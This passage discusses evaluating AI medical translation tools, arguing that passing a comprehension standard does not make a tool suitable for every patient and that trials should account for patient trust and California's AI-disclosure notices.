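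Passing a comprehension standard doesn't make a tool suitable for every patient. *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare* recommends that guidelines help clinicians decide whether to use AI translation, based on the complexity of the care and whether the patient has enough health literacy to follow it. If a tool were approved under a comprehension standard, a clinician might reasonably assume it was suitable without considering either factor.

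In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Lynch, Witt and Fernandez set out a research agenda on how patients perceive AI language services, how these services affect trust and comprehension, and how hospitals should introduce them. They also recommend a governance system to limit harm. Trust matters to the design of a comprehension trial because someone who understands an instruction but distrusts its source may not follow it, or may phone the hospital to check, which could be the safer response. Researchers usually hide which version is AI-generated, so their trials can't detect either effect. Patients in California may receive a notice that a text is AI-generated, so at least some readers in a trial should see the same notice.
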